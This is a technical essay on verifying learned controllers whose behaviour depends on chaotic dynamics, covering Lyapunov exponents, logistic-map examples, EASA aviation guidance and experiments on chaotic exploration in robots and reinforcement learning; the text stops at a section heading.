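# Can We Verify Learned Controllers Whose Usefulness Depends on Chaotic Dynamics?

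## What would it mean to verify a controller that relies on chaos?

Verifying a control system means proving that it meets a stated requirement from every starting condition, and under every disturbance, that the requirement allows. For a thermostat or a simple autopilot, the proof usually relies on the system settling towards a set point while small errors die out. Some robots and learning agents behave chaotically instead, either because their designers put chaotic dynamics into the controller or because training produced them. The irregular motion can get a robot out of a corner where regular behaviour would leave it stuck, but chaos also makes small errors grow, so nobody can predict for long what the machine will do. Whether a useful proof is still possible depends on the requirement.

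### Controllers, plants and chaos

A controller is the rule or network that turns sensor readings into actions. The plant is the system it acts on, such as a robot's body in a room or a simulated pendulum. The two form a closed loop because each action changes the plant, which changes the next sensor reading and, in turn, the next action.

Many controllers also have memory. A recurrent network's next internal state depends on its previous one as well as on the current input, so the network can keep changing while its input stays constant. A spiking neuron accumulates input until the total reaches a threshold, then emits a brief pulse and resets. The input accumulated between pulses is also memory. The state of the closed loop therefore includes the controller's memory along with the plant's position and speed. Two identical robots in the same place, with the same sensor readings, may turn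 different ways because their memories differ.

Chaos is bounded deterministic motion in which nearby starting states separate exponentially fast on average. Work on reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, often conflates it with randomness, as Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, point out. A chaotic system contains no dice. Exactly the same start gives exactly the same motion, and the unpredictability comes from differences too small to measure. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average exponential rate at which such a difference grows or shrinks:

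$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the initial distance between two trajectories and $\delta_t$ is the distance after time $t$. A system with several dimensions has several exponents, and the largest one limits how far ahead we can predict the state. If this exponent $\lambda$ is positive, small errors grow roughly like $e^{\lambda t}$, and the Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is the timescale on which forecasts of the state stop being useful.

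### A chaotic signal in one line of arithmetic

Suppose a wheeled robot stores a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and replaces it at every step with $4x(1-x)$. This rule is the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. The new value sets the robot's steering angle, which varies linearly from 30 degrees left at 0 to 30 degrees right at 1.

If two copies of the robot start from 0.3 and 0.300001, their signals after ten steps are 0.0434 and 0.0430, and the robots still steer almost alike. After twenty steps the signals are 0.942 and 0.033, so one robot is turning hard right and the other hard left.

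The change of variable $x = \sin^2\theta$ shows why. It gives $4x(1-x) = 4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2 2\theta$, so each step of the map doubles the angle and any error in it. The Lyapunov exponent is therefore $\ln 2$, about 0.69 per step. Twenty steps multiply an error by just over a million, so an error of one millionth grows to order one. It then stops growing because $x$ stays between 0 and 1. Better instruments help very little, since measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten steps.

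Yet the signal always stays between 0 and 1, and the proof takes one line. For any $x$ in that interval, $x(1-x)$ lies between 0 and 1/4, so $4x(1-x)$ lies between 0 and 1. This holds for every starting value in the interval and any number of steps. The interval is called an invariant set because trajectories inside it never leave.

The exponent played no part in that proof. The rule $x \to 2x$ also doubles every error and has exponent $\ln 2$, but its values run off to infinity. Some authors infer boundedness from the whole set of exponents. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, class a system as chaotic if its largest exponent is positive and the sum of all its exponents is negative, and as unstable if both are positive. Their rule would class the logistic map as unstable, because its only exponent is positive. But the map stays bounded because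 it folds the interval over on itself, so that 0.3 and 0.7, for example, both lead to 0.84. Knowing how small errors grow is therefore not enough to establish that the motion stays bounded, which needs its own proof.

### Path, containment and goal

Someone who asks for a guarantee about this robot might mean any of three things.

Someone verifying the controller might want to predict exactly where the signal or the robot will be at a given step. If the starting value is uncertain by a millionth, that forecast fails after about twenty steps. A better method of calculation wouldn't help, because the error comes from not knowing the starting value exactly.

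Someone asking for verification might want a containment guarantee, a proof that every trajectory stays inside a stated safe set. The one-line argument proves this only for the signal. It shows that the steering angle stays within 30 degrees either way, but it does not bound the robot's position. A robot can still drive off a table with its wheels at a permitted angle. The safe set that matters is usually a region of the plant's states, so the proof has to cover the whole closed loop or rely on a separate safety filter that overrides dangerous commands.

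Or they might want to know that the robot reaches a goal. Suppose it is wedged against a wall and only a hard right turn, with a signal above 0.9, will free it. The long-run statistics look encouraging, because for almost every start the signal spends about one step in five above 0.9. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate this kind of regularity with the logistic map, where two nearby trajectories soon lose all resemblance but the histogram of visited values converges to a fixed shape.

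But "almost every" allows exceptions. A signal that starts at 0.75 stays there, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the robot steers gently right against the wall forever. A signal that starts at 0.5 goes to 1, then to 0, and remains there. Signals that start very close to 0.75 do get away, but slowly. From a millionth away, the signal needs 18 or 19 steps to pass 0.9, and closer starts need more, so no single deadline holds for all the starts that eventually succeed. An escape guarantee, a proof that the agent leaves a stuck state within a stated time, must therefore specify either the starts it covers or the probability of success over some distribution of starts.

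The start at 0.75 also shows that the other guarantees do little to ensure that the robot gets free. From there, the path is perfectly predictable and the signal stays within its bounds, but the robot never escapes.

### What a proof covers, and what it is about

Most evidence about learned controllers comes from test runs. In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a tutorial on proof methods for control loops that contain neural networks, Everett (2021) accepts that good test statistics can indicate that a network has learned something useful. Those statistics don't establish how much confidence a particular decision deserves. If a thousand independent runs produce no failure, a standard statistical bound puts the failure rate below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the testers drew the starting states from the same distribution the controller will face in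 operation. Even with a failure rate that low, the controller could still fail every time from particular starting states.

Chaos makes each run less informative. In a stable system, neighbouring starts lead to similar states, so one run is fair evidence about its neighbours. In the logistic map, a run from 0.3 is hardly evidence about the run from 0.300001 after step twenty. Random testing would also have almost no chance of hitting exactly 0.75. But a programmer might well choose 0.75 or 0.5 as a simple default value for the memory, and the fault would then appear in every robot that left the factory.

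Everett's alternative is to compute with sets of states. The reachable set contains all the states that the closed loop can be in at a given time, from any allowed start. If a computed set is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and includes no dangerous state, the system is safe at that time. If the whole computed set is inside the goal region, every trajectory has arrived. The same calculation can therefore support claims about both safety and success, and some machines need one more than the other. Everett lists autonomous vehicles, passenger aircraft and surgical robots as systems that need safety guarantees. Operators of a robot that explores an ocean or another planet need assurance that an expensive, one-time experiment will succeed.

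Any such proof is about a model, and Everett notes that a gap usually remains between the model an engineer designs with and the system that goes into service. The logistic map shows how much a small gap can matter. Suppose someone builds the signal generator as an analogue circuit, and component tolerances turn the coefficient 4 into 4.01. A signal of 0.5 now goes to 1.0025, which is outside the interval. The next value is about −0.01, and from there the signal becomes more and more negative, roughly quadrupling in size at each step. The one-line proof is still correct for a coefficient of 4, but it doesn't apply to the circuit that was built.

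A careful designer would leave a margin. With a coefficient of 3.9, the highest possible value is 0.975, and the same argument proves containment for every coefficient between 0 and 4, so a tolerance of 0.1 is safe. That tolerance does not guarantee chaos, however. At 3.83, the signal settles from nearly all starting values into a repeating cycle of about 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. A manufacturing error can therefore remove the irregular motion the robot was supposed to rely on without invalidating the safety proof.

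### What aviation guidance demands of a learned component

Aviation has some of the most detailed guidance on assurance for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose second issue dates from March 2024. Level 1 systems assist a human, and Level 2 systems work in a team with one. The guidance is preparatory and not yet binding, but it is specific enough that we can check the robot with the chaotic signal against it.

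EASA distinguishes determinism from predictability. A system is deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. Its predictability is the degree to which its state can be forecast correctly and quantitatively. By these definitions, the logistic map on a digital computer is very poorly predictable but deterministic, provided that the inputs include the stored value of $x$ and the arithmetic does not change.

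EASA's objectives for training, verifying and implementing a model make neither a condition of approval. EASA requires repeatability only for training, where the applicant must show that the process is reproducible and analyse how far changes in the training data would alter the resulting model. For the finished model, the applicant must verify behaviour against the stated requirements, test robustness in adverse conditions, and verify stability throughout the operational design domain, which is the full range of conditions the component is designed for.

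Stability has an exact meaning in the paper. A change in the input smaller than some $\delta$ must change the output by less than some $\varepsilon$:

$$\lVert x' - x\rVert < \delta \ \Rightarrow\ \lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert < \varepsilon$$

So EASA demands something closer to bounded outputs than to repeatable ones, but it bounds how much the output *changes*, which is stricter than keeping the output within a range. Whether the chaotic signal meets this definition depends on how many steps $f$ covers. A single step of the logistic map magnifies a difference at most fourfold, so it meets the definition with $\varepsilon = 4\delta$. If $f$ covers twenty steps, a change of a millionth in the input can move the output across most of its range, so the signal can't meet the definition with any useful $\varepsilon$. The choice of $f$ hardly arises for a network that labels single images, but it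 could determine whether a controller with memory meets the definition, which doesn't specify how to choose.

EASA will not yet accept online learning, in which the model's parameters keep changing in service. This does not exclude a chaotic recurrent controller with fixed parameters, since only its memory changes. EASA considers formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, a promising way to show robustness, but still limited to local evaluations. It also acknowledges that machine learning brings "new limitations in terms of predictability". For supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, EASA will at first accept only applications whose learned components stay out of the two highest design assurance levels for airborne equipment. It sets this limit because experience with the guidance in operation is still limited and, for the most critical uses, some of the methods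 for showing compliance are not yet available.

The second issue leaves reinforcement learning for later, which excludes many of the controllers that might use chaos. EASA (2026) proposes a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. The consultation ran until 12 August 2026. Formal rulemaking has started separately, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation. Industry standards are further behind on reinforcement learning. The *WG 114* page of EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, lists a gap analysis on the subject as a draft with a target date of June 2027.

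### Must safe behaviour be predictable?

Young and Pugeault make the most direct case against chaotic controllers. They trained agents on simulated control tasks and found that many of the resulting closed loops were chaotic. In one example, they changed the initial torso angle of a simulated walker by 0.0005 degrees. After about fifty steps its motion had diverged markedly, and the total reward diverged too. A real robot's state can be measured only with noisy sensors, so its operators cannot predict its long-term behaviour if the closed loop is chaotic. Young and Pugeault conclude that the operators therefore cannot guarantee safe and reliable behaviour, even when the agent performs well on average.

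The opposite view is that safety does not require knowing the path. A requirement such as "stay off the stairs" specifies a set of states, and any trajectory that avoids the stairs satisfies it. If a proof covers all trajectories together, their divergence inside the safe set does not matter. Chaotic motion is bounded by definition, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe a chaotic system's attractor, the set towards which its trajectories settle, as a bounded region that confines them.

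The second view is right about the logic. The steering signal is both unpredictable and provably bounded, so "we cannot predict it" does not imply "we cannot guarantee that it is safe" without a further premise. Young and Pugeault's experiments partly supply such a premise for their own agents, since tiny differences changed how well the walker performed and nobody had a proof that limited the damage. Their evidence counts against relying on an average score, but it does not show that a useful bound is impossible.

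But predictability has uses besides safety in the narrow sense. People who work next to a machine keep out of its way by anticipating its movements, and EASA lists anticipating a system's behaviour as one reason end users need explanations. An accident investigator may want to replay what happened. For a chaotic controller, this takes a complete record of the inputs and the exact contents of its memory, because a replay from an approximate record would soon diverge from the original events. Some tasks also specify the path. A robot that has to meet a conveyor belt at a given second needs a forecast, or at least a feedback rule that removes the errors in time.

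Proving a bound does not by itself make it useful. The bounds on the chaotic attractor may be wide enough to include the stairs. Even the proof about the steering signal may add nothing to the robot's safety if its front wheels could never turn more than 30 degrees anyway.

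## How does chaotic motion free a stuck agent, and would random noise do as well?

Chaos makes a controller harder to predict and test, so a designer needs a good reason to use it. The usual reason is that irregular movement frees an agent from places where regular movement keeps it stuck. But a random-number generator also produces irregular movement, and engineers can often switch it off after training. To justify chaos, an experiment has to compare it with both regular and random movement, and several of the best-known experiments omit the comparison with random movement.

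### A walking robot with its foot in a hole

AMOS-WD06 is a six-legged robot about 40 centimetres long, with 18 motors in its legs. Steingrube, Timme and colleagues (2010), in *Self-organized adaptation of a simple neural circuit enables complex robot behaviour*, drove all its gaits from a circuit of just two artificial neurons. Each neuron has an activity $x_i$ between 0 and 1, which changes at every time step:

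$$x_i(t+1)=\sigma\Big(\theta_i+\sum_{j=1}^{2}w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+c_i(t)\Big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $\theta_i$ is a constant bias and $c_i$ is a control signal. Without the control signal, the circuit is chaotic. Its designers chose constants that produce this chaos, including a very strong negative connection (−22) from one neuron to itself.

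Walking needs a rhythm, and a chaotic attractor contains many. Some of its trajectories are periodic orbits, which repeat exactly every $p$ steps but are unstable, so the slightest deviation carries the system away from them. The value 0.75 in the logistic map is the simplest kind, an orbit of period one. Steingrube and colleagues hold the circuit on a chosen orbit by feeding back the difference between its present activity and its activity $p$ steps ago:

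$$c_i(t)=\mu\sum_{j=1}^{2} w_{ij}\,\big[x_j(t)-x_j(t-p)\big]$$

The circuit applies this signal once every $p+1$ steps. On those steps, the connections carry $(1+\mu)\,x_j(t)-\mu\,x_j(t-p)$ instead of $x_j(t)$. For $\mu$ between −1 and 0, this is a weighted average of present and past activity. The strength $\mu$ starts at −1, which gives weight only to past activity, and rises in proportion to the squared mismatch between present and past activity. Once the activity repeats every $p$ steps, the mismatch is zero, the control signal vanishes and $\mu$ stops changing. The robot then walks to a rhythm that the uncontrolled circuit already contained but could not sustain.

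The same method works on the logistic map. Close to 0.75, each ordinary step multiplies a small deviation by −2. If every second step uses the weighted average instead, two steps together multiply the deviation by $4+6\mu$. At $\mu=-1$ this factor is −2, so the deviation still grows. Once $\mu$ rises above −5/6 the deviation shrinks, and at −0.7 each pair of steps cuts it to about a fifth, whereas without control it would quadruple.

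The controller selects a period based on the robot's sensors, and each period produces a different gait. Period 4 gives a fast gait, period 5 ordinary walking on a level floor, and period 8 a slower gait for upward slopes and rough ground. When a foot loses contact with the ground, the controller selects no period, so the control signal drops to zero and the circuit returns to chaos. In the trapped leg, the chaotic signal also drives the outermost joint, which normally stays bent. The foot moves forwards, backwards, up, down and sideways, with larger strokes than usual, until it finds a foothold.

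Steingrube and colleagues show one such escape by a front leg and, for comparison, an attempt with a periodic gait that never lifted the leg out of the hole. The supplement, *Self-organized adaptation of simple neural circuits enables complex robot behavior*, adds photographs of a hind leg getting out of a small hole in about 10 seconds and a bigger one in about 14, and a video in which the robot frees itself with chaos and fails without it. They give no number of trials or success rate, so the comparison rests on a handful of demonstrations. It also doesn't include a random signal, which might have freed the leg just as quickly. It is unclear whether the periodic gait could use the outer joint and reach as far as the chaotic one. If it couldn't, the chaotic gait's success would be partly due to the extra movement rather than its irregularity.

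The paper's main argument for using chaos instead of a random-number generator is that a single circuit can produce every gait and the irregular search, and can switch quickly between gaits by passing briefly through chaos. This is a sensible reason for the design, but it doesn't establish whether chaotic or random movement frees a leg sooner.

Learning played a small part, since the designers set the circuit's constants by hand, as well as the table that maps sensor readings to periods, including the entry that lets the circuit become chaotic. In separate experiments, one additional neuron learned to choose the period. On a steep slope, the robot tried one gait after another until the motors' current fell to its level on flat ground, and it settled on the slow gait of period 9. It also learned to start the fastest gait at the sound of something approaching from behind. Neither experiment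 involved a trapped leg. Someone verifying the escape behaviour would therefore have short, fully known equations for the chaotic circuit but would lack such equations for the body and the hole.

### Chaos and noise with the same statistics

We have no comparison with random noise for the walking robot, but we can make one for the wheeled robot that steers by the logistic map. Suppose again that the wheeled robot is wedged against a wall and needs one signal above 0.9 to get free. A second robot, in the same position, instead draws a new random number at every step from the chaotic signal's long-run distribution. The two signals are therefore identical by the usual statistics, and each exceeds 0.9 in about 20 per cent of steps.

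The chaotic robot is less likely than the random one to stay stuck for long. Over ten steps, the random robot has about a 1 in 10 chance of never producing the value it needs. For the chaotic robot, with a starting value drawn from the same histogram, the chance is about 1 in 120. Over twenty steps, the chances are roughly 1 in 100 and 1 in 65,000. The map can keep its values below 0.9 for long only by passing very close to 0 or 0.75, and it soon moves them away from both. Random draws are independent, so a long run of low values doesn't make a high one more likely.

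If escaping the trap instead takes two hard right turns in a row, the chaotic robot can never escape, whatever value it starts from. A hard right turn needs a value above 0.9, and the map's next value is then below 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. The random robot escapes after about 29 steps on average.

Even when chaos and noise visit the same values equally often, which one works better depends on how well the order of the chaotic moves suits the trap. Success with one chaotic generator on one task is therefore weak evidence about chaos in general, especially if the experimenter tried several generators or adjusted the constants first.

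### Letting poor performance switch the chaos on

In AMOS-WD06 a missing foothold triggers the chaos. A more general trigger is failure. Shim and Husbands (2012), in *Chaotic Exploration and Learning of Locomotion Behaviors*, simulated a swimmer with four finned arms and a four-legged walker, and gave each joint a pair of oscillators. At first the joints had no active connections with one another and interacted only through the body. Each stroke moved the whole robot, which changed the sensor readings from the other limbs.

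Such a body has several stable rhythms, most of them useless. In more than a thousand runs without any search, the swimmer settled into six kinds of movement. Swimming straight and in circles scored 0.7 and 0.6 for speed. The other four, which included spinning, vibrating and strokes that cancelled each other out, scored 0.06 or less, and the robot is stuck when it keeps repeating one of them.

Shim and Husbands get it out with a parameter $b$ that unbalances the two oscillators in each pair. At zero, the rhythms are stable, and near its maximum the system is chaotic. The robot's speed $E$ controls $b$ through these equations:

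$$\tau_b\frac{db}{dt}=-b+b_{\max}\,G\!\left(\frac{E}{E_d}\right),\qquad G(r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{16r-8}},\qquad \tau_d\frac{dE_d}{dt}=-E_d+E$$

The desired speed $E_d$ is a slow running average of the actual speed, and the constants $\tau_b$ and $\tau_d$ set how quickly $b$ and $E_d$ respond. At a quarter of the desired speed, $G$ is 0.98 and $b$ climbs towards its maximum, while at three quarters $G$ is only 0.02. At the desired speed, the controller sets $G$ to exactly zero, so $b$ decays and the robot locks into whatever rhythm it has found. A learning rule then activates connections between the oscillators, which makes the rhythm more durable.

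In 100 simulations with the search and 100 without, the search clearly shifted outcomes towards the fast strokes. It could also repair a gait. In one run, Shim and Husbands cut a fin to a tenth of its length while the robot was swimming. The robot slowed, the chaos returned, and within a few hundred cycles the robot had found a different stroke that suited its damaged body.

However, under this feedback, a robot that stays stuck for long enough begins to count as performing well. Some trajectories that left the motionless pattern fell straight back into it. Meanwhile, the desired speed kept falling towards the actual speed, which was close to zero, so the chaos switched off sooner. Automatically adjusting the sensor signals reduced the problem, and the swimmer then generally settled within 1,000 cycles. Without the adjustment, some runs took up to ten times as long, and others stayed locked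 in spinning or vibrating while $b$ hovered just above zero.

In *Incremental embodied chaotic exploration of self-organized motor behaviors with proprioceptor adaptation* (2015), Shim and Husbands made the desired performance fall five times more slowly than it rises, and let the robot search repeatedly while it adjusted its reflexes. They also studied a much simpler system, a weight held by three artificial muscles. Its two stable rhythms persisted over most of the control parameter's range and merged into chaos only near the top. Only strong destabilisation could move the system from one rhythm to the other.

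These experiments compare chaotic search with no search. The obvious alternative to test would keep the same feedback law but use $b$ to set the size of a random disturbance, which would also grow when the robot performs badly and shrink when it performs well. Shim and Husbands cite two earlier studies in which a chaotic generator outperformed a random one, but those studies used chaos as an external source of disturbance, whereas the swimmer's chaos arises from the joint motion of its oscillators and body. Their own results are good evidence for the feedback law, but they don't isolate what chaos adds to it.

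### What standard reinforcement learning uses instead

A learning agent has to try actions that its current policy, its rule for choosing actions, would not select. Standard methods use random numbers for this. The simplest picks a random action with a small fixed probability. Another picks actions at random but gives those with higher estimated value a higher probability. For continuous actions, such as a motor's torque, the usual method is action noise, which adds a random number to the action the policy computes.

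An entropy bonus works differently, by paying the agent to stay unpredictable. Training maximises

$$J=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\pi(a\mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the value of unpredictability relative to reward. The entropy $\mathcal H$ is zero when the policy always picks the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Suppose an agent chooses once between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns nothing. With $\alpha=0.5$, the best policy picks the better action about 88 per cent of the time. If the two actions earn the same, it picks each half the time. The bonus therefore concentrates randomness where it costs little reward.

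That makes it a stronger alternative to chaos than plain action noise is. An agent trained with an entropy bonus varies its randomness from state to state, so it largely avoids the objection, made by advocates of chaotic exploration, that random exploration ignores the agent's situation. The objection does apply to noise of a fixed size.

### A chaotic network in place of the noise

The most direct attempt to separate chaos from noise comes from Matsuki, Sakemi and Aihara (2024), in *Chaos-based reinforcement learning with TD3*. TD3 is a standard algorithm for continuous actions. It trains one network to choose actions and two others to estimate how much reward will follow, and it normally explores by action noise. Matsuki and colleagues removed the noise and put a reservoir into the network that chooses actions. A reservoir is a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and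 stay fixed during training. Theirs had 256 neurons:

$$x_t=\tanh\big(g\,W x_{t-1}+W_{\text{in}}u_t\big),\qquad a_t=\tanh\big(W_{\text{out}}[x_t;u_t]\big)$$

The vector $x_t$ holds the neurons' activity, $a_t$ is the action, and $u_t$ contains five numbers that describe the agent's position and its distance from the goal. Training changes only the output weights $W_{\text{out}}$, which are applied to the reservoir's activity and, through a bypass, directly to the five numbers. The matrix $W$ has a spectral radius of 1 (its largest eigenvalue has size 1), so $g$ sets the strength of the recurrent connections. The influence of past activity fades when $g$ is well below 1, and the reservoir is chaotic when $g$ is far enough above 1. The main experiments used $g = 2.2$.

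The agent was a point in a 20-by-20 field and had to reach a circle of radius 2 within 200 steps. Matsuki and colleagues trained it for 20,000 steps and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. TD3 normally trains on random samples from a store of past experience. To remove this hidden source of exploration, they made the store no larger than one training batch, 64 steps, so there was nothing to choose at random. As the agents learned to reach the goal, they wandered less.

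To measure sensitivity to starting position, the tests used eight starting points and eight more displaced by 0.002 in each coordinate, a ten-thousandth of the width of the field. In one example from before training, the agent that started at (10, 18) headed for a wall and never reached the goal. The agent that started at (10.002, 18.002) stayed close to the first agent's path for a while, then left it and reached the goal. After 8,000 training steps, both agents succeeded by different routes. The example from before training illustrates chaos but doesn't show that chaos is beneficial, since the same shift in the opposite direction turns success into failure.

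The controls show more about what the reservoir contributes. Two replaced it with an ordinary network of 256 neurons, which has no memory, one trained with action noise and the other without. Another replaced the reservoir's activity with a new vector of random numbers at every step.

| Source of exploration | First goal | After the goal moved |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic reservoir, $g=2.2$ | Learned | Learned the new goal |
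| Ordinary network, no noise | Failed | Not reported |
| Ordinary network, action noise | Learned | Not reported |
| Random vector in place of the reservoir | Learned, more slowly | Failed |

On the first goal, chaos could replace random noise but did not outperform it. When the noise was turned off for testing, the ordinary network took straighter paths than the chaotic agent.

Matsuki and colleagues found firmer evidence that the reservoir's own activity drives the exploration when they varied $g$ from 0 to 12 in steps of 0.2, with 100 seeds at each value. They counted an agent as successful only if it reached the goal from all sixteen test positions. The success rate began to rise once $g$ passed about 1, and most agents succeeded above about 2. Nothing else about the agent changed, so the strength of the recurrent activity must account for the improvement. But the experiment varied $g$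 rather than a measured Lyapunov exponent, so it locates the onset of chaos only roughly.

In a harder test, the goal jumped to the other side of the field after 20,000 steps and training continued for another 30,000. The agent with $g=2.2$ began to wander again and found the new goal. Agents with very large $g$ did worse, although retraining for much longer (180,000 steps) narrowed the gap. At $g=5$, the bypass weights to the output were larger than at 2.2, and the weights from the reservoir were small by comparison. This suggests that the agent had learned to steer by its position and ignore a reservoir that was too erratic, and then needed many updates to reverse the large weights. The random vector led to the same imbalance in the output weights.

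The random vector in the bottom row of the table contains no information about where the agent is, whereas the reservoir receives the agent's position at every step and its activity reflects it. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that chaos succeeds where noise fails. Matsuki and colleagues conclude much the same, that the reservoir is more than a source of noise. This supports the value of activity that depends on the agent's situation, which a reservoir with $g=0.9$ and some action noise would also have. Such a reservoir might have coped with the move just as well.

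The most important missing result is how ordinary TD3, with its usual noise, performs on the moved goal. Without it, we can't tell whether the chaotic agent has an advantage or whether any competent learner would recover as well. The task is also very small. Matsuki and colleagues acknowledge that chaos-based learning has yet to master standard benchmarks, such as Atari games and simulated robots.

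### Training the sensitivity itself

A reservoir stays chaotic because training doesn't change its internal connections, but this also prevents the agent from learning better internal dynamics. Katsunari Shibata, who developed chaos-based reinforcement learning with colleagues, also kept these connections fixed in a 2017 study with Goto, *New Reinforcement Learning Using a Chaotic Neural Network for Emergence of "Thinking"*, because training them did not work well. They taught a simulated two-wheeled robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, with no external noise. The estimated Lyapunov exponent of the robot and its surroundings fell during training but stayed above zero. The estimate averages how much small differences in the network's memory grew in a single step across 64 arrangements, so it describes local stretching better than long-run behaviour. The trained robot still made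 some sudden, unexplained turns.

Shibata (2025), in *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors*, found a way to train the recurrent connections as well. The method, Dynamic RL, acts on each neuron's sensitivity:

$$s=f'(U)\,\lVert w\rVert$$

Here $w$ is the vector of the neuron's input weights, $U$ is its total input including its bias, and $f'$ is the slope of its response curve at that point. The sensitivity is the largest factor by which the neuron can magnify a small change in its inputs. After each step, the agent compares the outcome with its forecast of future reward. The difference, $\hat r$, is positive if things went better than forecast, and the weights change by

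$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\hat r\,\nabla_{w}s$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After a pleasant surprise, sensitivity falls, so similar situations lead to similar actions and the agent tends to repeat itself. After a disappointment, sensitivity rises and trajectories that were close together spread apart. A safeguard, which Shibata calls sensitivity adjustment learning, takes over whenever a neuron's average sensitivity drops below a set level and pushes it back up. Without it, the activity can settle down so far that exploration stops.

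Shibata compared Dynamic RL with conventional learning that explores by noise, using a navigation task that requires memory because the agent must visit one place before another to earn its reward. Each version had 40 runs. Dynamic RL succeeded in 36, and the conventional learner in only about 40 per cent. When Shibata added the sensitivity safeguard, which keeps the neurons responsive, to the conventional learner, it also succeeded in 36. The safeguard therefore accounted for most of the initial gap, and with it noise worked as well as chaos on this task.

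The two learners differed again when the task changed. Halfway through each run, Shibata swapped the agent's two outputs, so that an attempt to move up and left took it down and right. Dynamic RL adapted faster than it had first learned the task, whereas the conventional learner with the safeguard took longer. In one sample of ten episodes just after the swap, the noisy agent finished in a corner eight times and the chaotic agent never did. A second task, in which the agent pushes a slider to spin a wheel, gave a similar result when Shibata reversed the direction that earned reward.

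This is better evidence than the walking and swimming robots provide, because the comparison includes noise and 40 runs of each version. It still doesn't isolate chaos, since the two learners also use different rules to change their weights. When Shibata switched off learning at the moment of the swap, the Dynamic RL agent moved to a corner and stayed there. Just before the swap, its estimated exponent for the new situation had been slightly below zero. The agent's existing dynamics were therefore not enough to free it, and when learning stayed on, the learning rule freed it by making the network more sensitive after repeated disappointments. A conventional agent with noise that grew after disappointments would be a closer comparison than the one Shibata used.

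Dynamic RL also has drawbacks. It took longer paths in tests than the conventional learner did, and its performance sometimes dropped suddenly during training. In two of the 40 runs, the agent exceeded the step limit in a test after doing well in training. Shibata asks other researchers not to continue the work and withholds his ideas for improving the method, because he believes this kind of exploration could grow into independent thinking and put humanity at risk. The two small tasks provide no direct evidence for or against that claim.

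### How much of the benefit belongs to chaos?

The experiments are good evidence that irregular motion can free an agent stuck in a rhythm or habit, and that chaos can supply this irregularity without a random-number generator. Reasonable evidence also suggests that exploration works better when it responds to the agent's state and failures. Neither kind of response is unique to chaos, since an entropy bonus makes randomness depend on the state and a simple feedback rule could make it depend on failure.

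Smoothness is another possible explanation. Shibata observed that the chaotic agent explored along smooth paths, because some of its neurons change slowly, while independent noise at every step produced jagged paths. A smooth path can carry an agent across a field when a jagged one keeps doubling back. Noise that changes gradually would remove this difference and is easy to generate.

A convincing experiment would change only the source of the disturbances and keep their size, the network and the learning rule the same. One way is to record the chaotic part of an agent's activity in one run and replay it in another. The replayed signal would have the same values in the same order, but it would no longer respond to what the agent is doing. If it worked as well as live chaos, the agent would need only the signal's pattern. If a shuffled version worked too, the order of the values wouldn't matter,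 and any noise with the right spread would do. Until someone runs a test like this, the evidence supports chaos as one workable source of variability but doesn't show that it is generally better than well-designed noise.

### Exploration that ends with training, and exploration that doesn't

For verification, when an agent explores can matter more than what drives the exploration. An agent that explores by adding noise to its actions needs the noise only while it learns. Before verification, engineers can remove the noise, and they can usually replace a policy trained with an entropy bonus with its average or most likely action, which leaves a fixed rule. That rule may still produce chaos in the closed loop, but the agent doesn't need it for exploration because training has ended.

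With the noise turned off, the agent no longer has a designed way to escape if it gets stuck in service. If the designers leave the noise on for that purpose, they have to verify the agent with the noise included. In the tests by Matsuki and colleagues, leaving the noise on also disrupted the straight paths of an agent that had already learned the task.

Chaotic exploration is harder to remove because it comes from the same equations as the skill. An engineer could reduce $g$ in a trained reservoir, but training fitted the output weights to the activity at the original $g$. The resulting network would be a different controller and need its own tests. Shibata lists the inability to separate exploration from the output as a drawback of Dynamic RL and gives it as the reason for the longer paths in tests.

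AMOS-WD06 is the clearest case of a machine that needs chaos in deployment, and its design narrows the verification problem. The chaotic mode starts when a foot loses contact with the ground, so engineers could verify the periodic gaits separately and concentrate the harder analysis on a leg searching for a foothold. They would also have to check the brief chaotic transitions between gaits.

The reservoir agent and Dynamic RL are harder to verify because both were still updating their weights when they recovered from a changed task. EASA's guidance does not yet accept this kind of online learning, and a proof about the delivered weights would not cover the weights after the next update. In principle, a verifier could treat the weights as part of the controller's memory and the learning rule as part of its equations, but for Shibata's navigation agent that would add tens of thousands of numbers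 to the state. Freezing the weights avoids this, but the agent with frozen weights stayed stuck in the corner.

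## What do Lyapunov exponents tell us about a learned controller?

The standard test for whether a robot controlled by a trained network will behave chaotically is to estimate the Lyapunov exponents of the closed loop, because an engineer cannot tell from the network's weights. Researchers using this test found positive exponents in ordinary reinforcement-learning agents whose designers had not tried to make them chaotic. How useful such an estimate is for verification depends on the guarantee in question and on how reliable the estimate is.

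### How to estimate a spectrum of exponents

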